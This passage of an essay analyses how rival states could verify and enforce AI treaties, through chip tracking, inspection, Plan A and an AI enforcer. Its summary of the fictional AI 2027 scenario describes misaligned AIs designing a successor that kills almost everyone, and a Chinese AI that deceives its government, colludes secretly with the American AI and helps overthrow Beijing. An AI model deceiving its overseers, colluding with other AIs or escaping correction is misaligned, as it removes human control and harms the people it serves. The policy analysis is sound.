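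Only a few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the production line to the data centre. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart compare physical inspection with security features built into the chips. They thought secure versions of these features were at least two years away. Until then, states would need inspectors, and perhaps cameras and guarded perimeters, at each other's most valuable sites, which would take a lot of political will.

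Finding out what the chips are doing probably requires several methods at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of verification for large-scale AI development and use. If each layer caught only half of all violations, and the layers failed independently, one violation in 64 would escape all six. But a government that knew about the layers would look for a way to defeat several together, so more violations than that would escape.

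### The "dead zone" objection

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Arms control is easiest when outsiders can tell a weapon from a civilian product, or when the technology has few uses and inspectors can look closely without learning much else. Nuclear technology mostly meets these conditions because its facilities are visible and its role in the economy is narrow. AI meets neither, because the same software can manage deliveries or a swarm of attack drones, and both armies and companies depend on AI. Inspectors who looked closely enough to catch a cheat would also see trade secrets and military weaknesses.

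Ben Harack is more optimistic. In *AI Verification* (2026), he argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. For example, a device attached to a server might, if it works, show inspectors that nobody is training a large model on it, without revealing anything else.

The objection also matters less for some treaties than for others. A limit on the total computing power each side may use for training applies equally to medical and military models, so inspectors don't have to tell them apart, as they would under a ban on military uses. P's treaty would be even harder to verify, because the same chips could run workers that P accepts and workers that P thinks may be suffering. P's inspectors would have to examine the design of the software, which may be Q's most valuable secret.

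Vaynman and Volpe propose deliberately making the difference visible. The leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and agree that military AI must carry watermarks, run on distinct hardware or follow special safety protocols. Companies might join to win government contracts at higher prices, to avoid exclusion from profitable markets, or to get help with the cost of complying. P and Q could borrow this idea and require approved workers to run on their own type of chip. Inspectors would then mostly count chips, although someone would still have to make sure that nothing else could run on them.

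### An enforcer that neither side controls

Inspectors can report a breach but can't punish it. Inside a country, people sign contracts with strangers because the state enforces contracts. States have occasionally created such a power over themselves. The American states handed control of their armed forces to a federal government, and members of the European Union gave up some of their sovereignty in return for rules that also bind the other members. But great powers have never trusted a world institution with enough force to restrain them. According to Forethought, this is because capturing an enforcer strong enough to be credible would become the biggest prize in politics.

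An AI might be easier to trust with such power than a human institution, because its designers could in principle build it to follow one set of rules indefinitely. Forethought imagines the United States and China jointly creating an impartial military that such AI systems would control. If it worked, states could spend less on weapons, and a declining state would lose its reason to strike first. People often call the danger of such a strike the Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who thought Sparta went to war because it feared the rise of Athens.

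P and Q might first have their AI systems negotiate a treaty. Those systems could inspect each other's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and jointly train a new AI to uphold the treaty. P and Q would hold the new AI's weights in joint custody, so that neither could alter them alone, and would then put the new AI in charge of some weapons.

Neither government would need to trust the enforcer completely, because the deal would only have to look better than the alternative, which could be war or hopeless inferiority within months. By then AI might already be running much of both armies and economies, and the adviser explaining the deal to Q's president might be one the president had relied on for years. The first agreement could be small, perhaps covering only one type of weapon. If it held, both sides would have reason to add others, and eventually to give up the option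 of force permanently so that neither had to worry about it again.

This plan has several weak points. Inspecting a model's weights doesn't yet show how the model will behave. One side could sabotage the joint training without the other noticing, and any tool for detecting sabotage would need checking too. A government might forbid its AI to bargain. Perhaps most seriously, one state could pull ahead before the enforcer is built.

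Supporters can reply that a deal needs only enough verification, and that people have managed with much cruder tools in courts and treaties, where nobody could look inside anyone's mind. That is fair for ordinary contracts, where a mistake costs some money, but less reassuring when a mistake could mean missing an army. High stakes give the rivals more reason to negotiate, but if P can't bear the risk of losing, it may attack during the talks. Much therefore depends on whether AI eases agreement faster than it increases the danger of someone taking everything.

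The enforcer also conflicts with intent alignment, since it is useful only if it refuses to help its operators cheat. The two states would have to build a powerful, armed system that neither could overrule or retrain, which is close to what many AI safety researchers are trying to prevent. And if the enforcer had experiences, P would have helped create the kind of digital worker it forbids and given it a job that never ended.

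### The treaty in *AI 2027*

Both endings of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, include an AI that enforces a treaty. In one ending, the United States and China stop an arms race in 2029 by replacing their rival systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both countries flourish. Inspectors watch each country replace its old chips. But Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in 2030. The systems that designed it were misaligned, meaning they had goals their makers never intended, and they gave it a compromise between those goals.

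In the other ending, the American AI obeys its operators and the Chinese one does not. The two negotiate privately and divide space according to each side's strength. They write a decoy treaty that gives both governments almost everything they want, and the machinery that enforces it also secretly enforces the real deal. The American AI tells the White House the truth, while the Chinese AI deceives Beijing. Around 2030, the Chinese AI helps protesters bring down the Chinese government.

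These stories are useful for testing the mechanism, though they are not evidence about what will happen. The two countries replace their chips gradually and at the same pace, and the new chips can run only the treaty AI. Suppose the replacement is 30 per cent complete when Q decides to cheat. Q would have to fight the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that now upholds the treaty, as well as all of P's. Even a hidden data centre becomes risky, because most of the owner's other computers run an AI that is required to find it. This seems to me the cleverest part of the scheme, since neither side needs the other's goodwill. But it works only if the new AI is what both governments think it is.

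The story also shows how a suspicious government might fail to find out whether its AI is aligned. American diplomats offer China a set of tests for its AI. The Chinese have their older models build and run the tests, which indicate that the AI is aligned. The Americans then ask how long that AI has been in charge of security at the data centres. Lie detectors don't help, because each side suspects the ones the other has built.

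P and Q would be safer than the characters, because their AI systems are obedient by assumption. But each government would have to know that the other's systems were obedient, and neither could take the other's word for it.

### The verified slowdown in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, presents a recommendation called Plan A, which the group says is not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. No AI enforces the deal at first, so it relies on inspection.

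*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the plan is meant to work when each side expects the other to cheat. The two sides would jointly control the supply of new chips, track down existing ones through customer records and power use, and move them to data centres where each side could audit the other's chips. The group estimates that this would account for 98.5 per cent of chips. If Q had five million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, the missing 1.5 per cent would be 75,000, nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI attributes to the Horinger data centre. The group calculates that a secret project using the missing chips would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

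The equipment would be cheap by the industry's standards. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in a summary of their podcast interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the initial hardware at less than $10 billion and the added cost of each new data centre at 0.1 to 1 per cent. Companies would publish their research methods, but customers' conversations would stay private. Both countries would raise a shared ceiling on AI capability together and limit economic growth to one doubling a year.

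Kokotajlo also wants the deal to be reversible. If it collapsed after some years, the two countries might have ten or a hundred times as much computing power as when they signed, and would race faster than before. He therefore wants the newest data centres built where the other side could destroy them, so that a country that cheated would lose much of the computing power it had hoped to use.

Even Plan A's authors think it is unlikely to happen. Rodriguez and Cox report odds of 5 to 20 per cent that it or something like it will, and about a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe even if it does. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A's authors also see a 48 per cent chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the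 policy needs. Kokotajlo's comparison with the Second World War is a partial answer. The Americans and Soviets planned the war together, with their staffs in constant contact, while Soviet spies were trying to learn about the American atomic bomb project. But a common enemy had already attacked them both.

Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A makes everything visible and then lets bargaining power decide what is allowed. In the scenario, governments ban training practices that most countries consider unsafe, with votes weighted by bargaining strength. If P and Q used this rule for digital workers, everyone would know from inspections exactly what Q was doing, and the stronger side would decide whether Q could continue.

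Plan A would also implicitly answer part of P and Q's question. From the mid-2030s, it relies on enormous numbers of AI systems as capable as the best human experts to work on alignment and much else. These systems are confined to guarded data centres and constantly monitored for safety, but P might call them prisoners. P's rule against such workers would either stop the plan or need an exception for it. The plan postpones the dispute between P and Q until their AI systems can negotiate it. At that later stage, each country may give its AI systems its own values or leave the choice to individuals and companies, and the systems bargain with each other over any conflicts.

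### Should a deal last for ever?

An enforceable treaty that prevents war may also preserve the values of whoever held power when it was signed. If the AI systems are loyal to leaders personally, a few leaders could divide the world among themselves and leave everyone else with nothing. An AI enforcer with a monopoly on force would not be threatened by rivals or by the deaths of rulers, as ordinary tyrannies are.

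A treaty that only banned attacks could still do great harm. If scientists proved, thirty years after the signing, that Q's workers were in agony, the enforcer would still protect Q's data centres from P, just as it would protect P's cities from Q. Such an enforcer in 1850 might have stopped the British warships that moved against Brazil's slave traders.

An expiry date would let P and Q correct such mistakes, but it would also weaken the deal. In the final year, neither side has any future cooperation to lose, so both have reason to cheat. Each can foresee this and may cheat a year earlier, and the same reasoning, repeated for each earlier year, can make the whole agreement fail. A treaty that might collapse at any time has a milder form of the problem. A 48 per cent chance of failure within ten years is about 6 per cent a year if the risk is constant. With that risk added to the earlier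 example, Q would gain from cheating that stayed hidden for five years, compared with seven before.

History gives little reason to expect treaties between rivals to last. *Introducing Plan A* points out that START and its successor, New START, lasted a few decades. Russia's war in Ukraine led to New START's suspension in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. At the failure rate the paper expects, Plan A would have about a 4 per cent chance of surviving for fifty years. The paper therefore proposes using the time to solve alignment and then, around 2040, replacing the temporary deal with a more permanent one, in which AI systems that everyone can trust would control nuclear weapons.

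Much depends on what happens if P and Q can't agree to renew the treaty. If it lapses unless both governments reauthorise it, the stronger one can threaten to walk away, which is why a fixed end date encourages racing. If the old terms continue until both agree on new ones, they have less reason to race, but whichever government prefers the old terms can block any change. Q would probably prefer the second rule if the treaty let it keep its workers.

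P and Q could instead agree now on who would decide later. The treaty might promise "humane treatment" and let a panel, or an AI that both sides had tested, decide what that means as the science improves. Contracts often use vague standards this way because the parties can't foresee everything. But a vague promise makes it easier for a powerful state to claim that it has kept its word.

Limiting the scope of the deal would reduce the damage from a mistake. Plan A's final arrangement gives AI systems control only over things like nuclear weapons, so that they can stop a coup or a war, while people continue to make ordinary policy. P and Q could permanently promise not to attack each other, but review the terms on digital workers every ten years. They could also leave persuasion and cultural change out of the treaty, so that Q's citizens could still change their minds.

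This compromise is probably better than making all the promises permanent or none of them, but it favours Q. After ten years, Q could refuse to renew its promises about the workers, and P would already have permanently given up the use of force. P would still have trade and persuasion, but these might not be enough against a much richer Q. P could insist that both sides' promises expire together, but then both states would have to start preparing for the day they ended.
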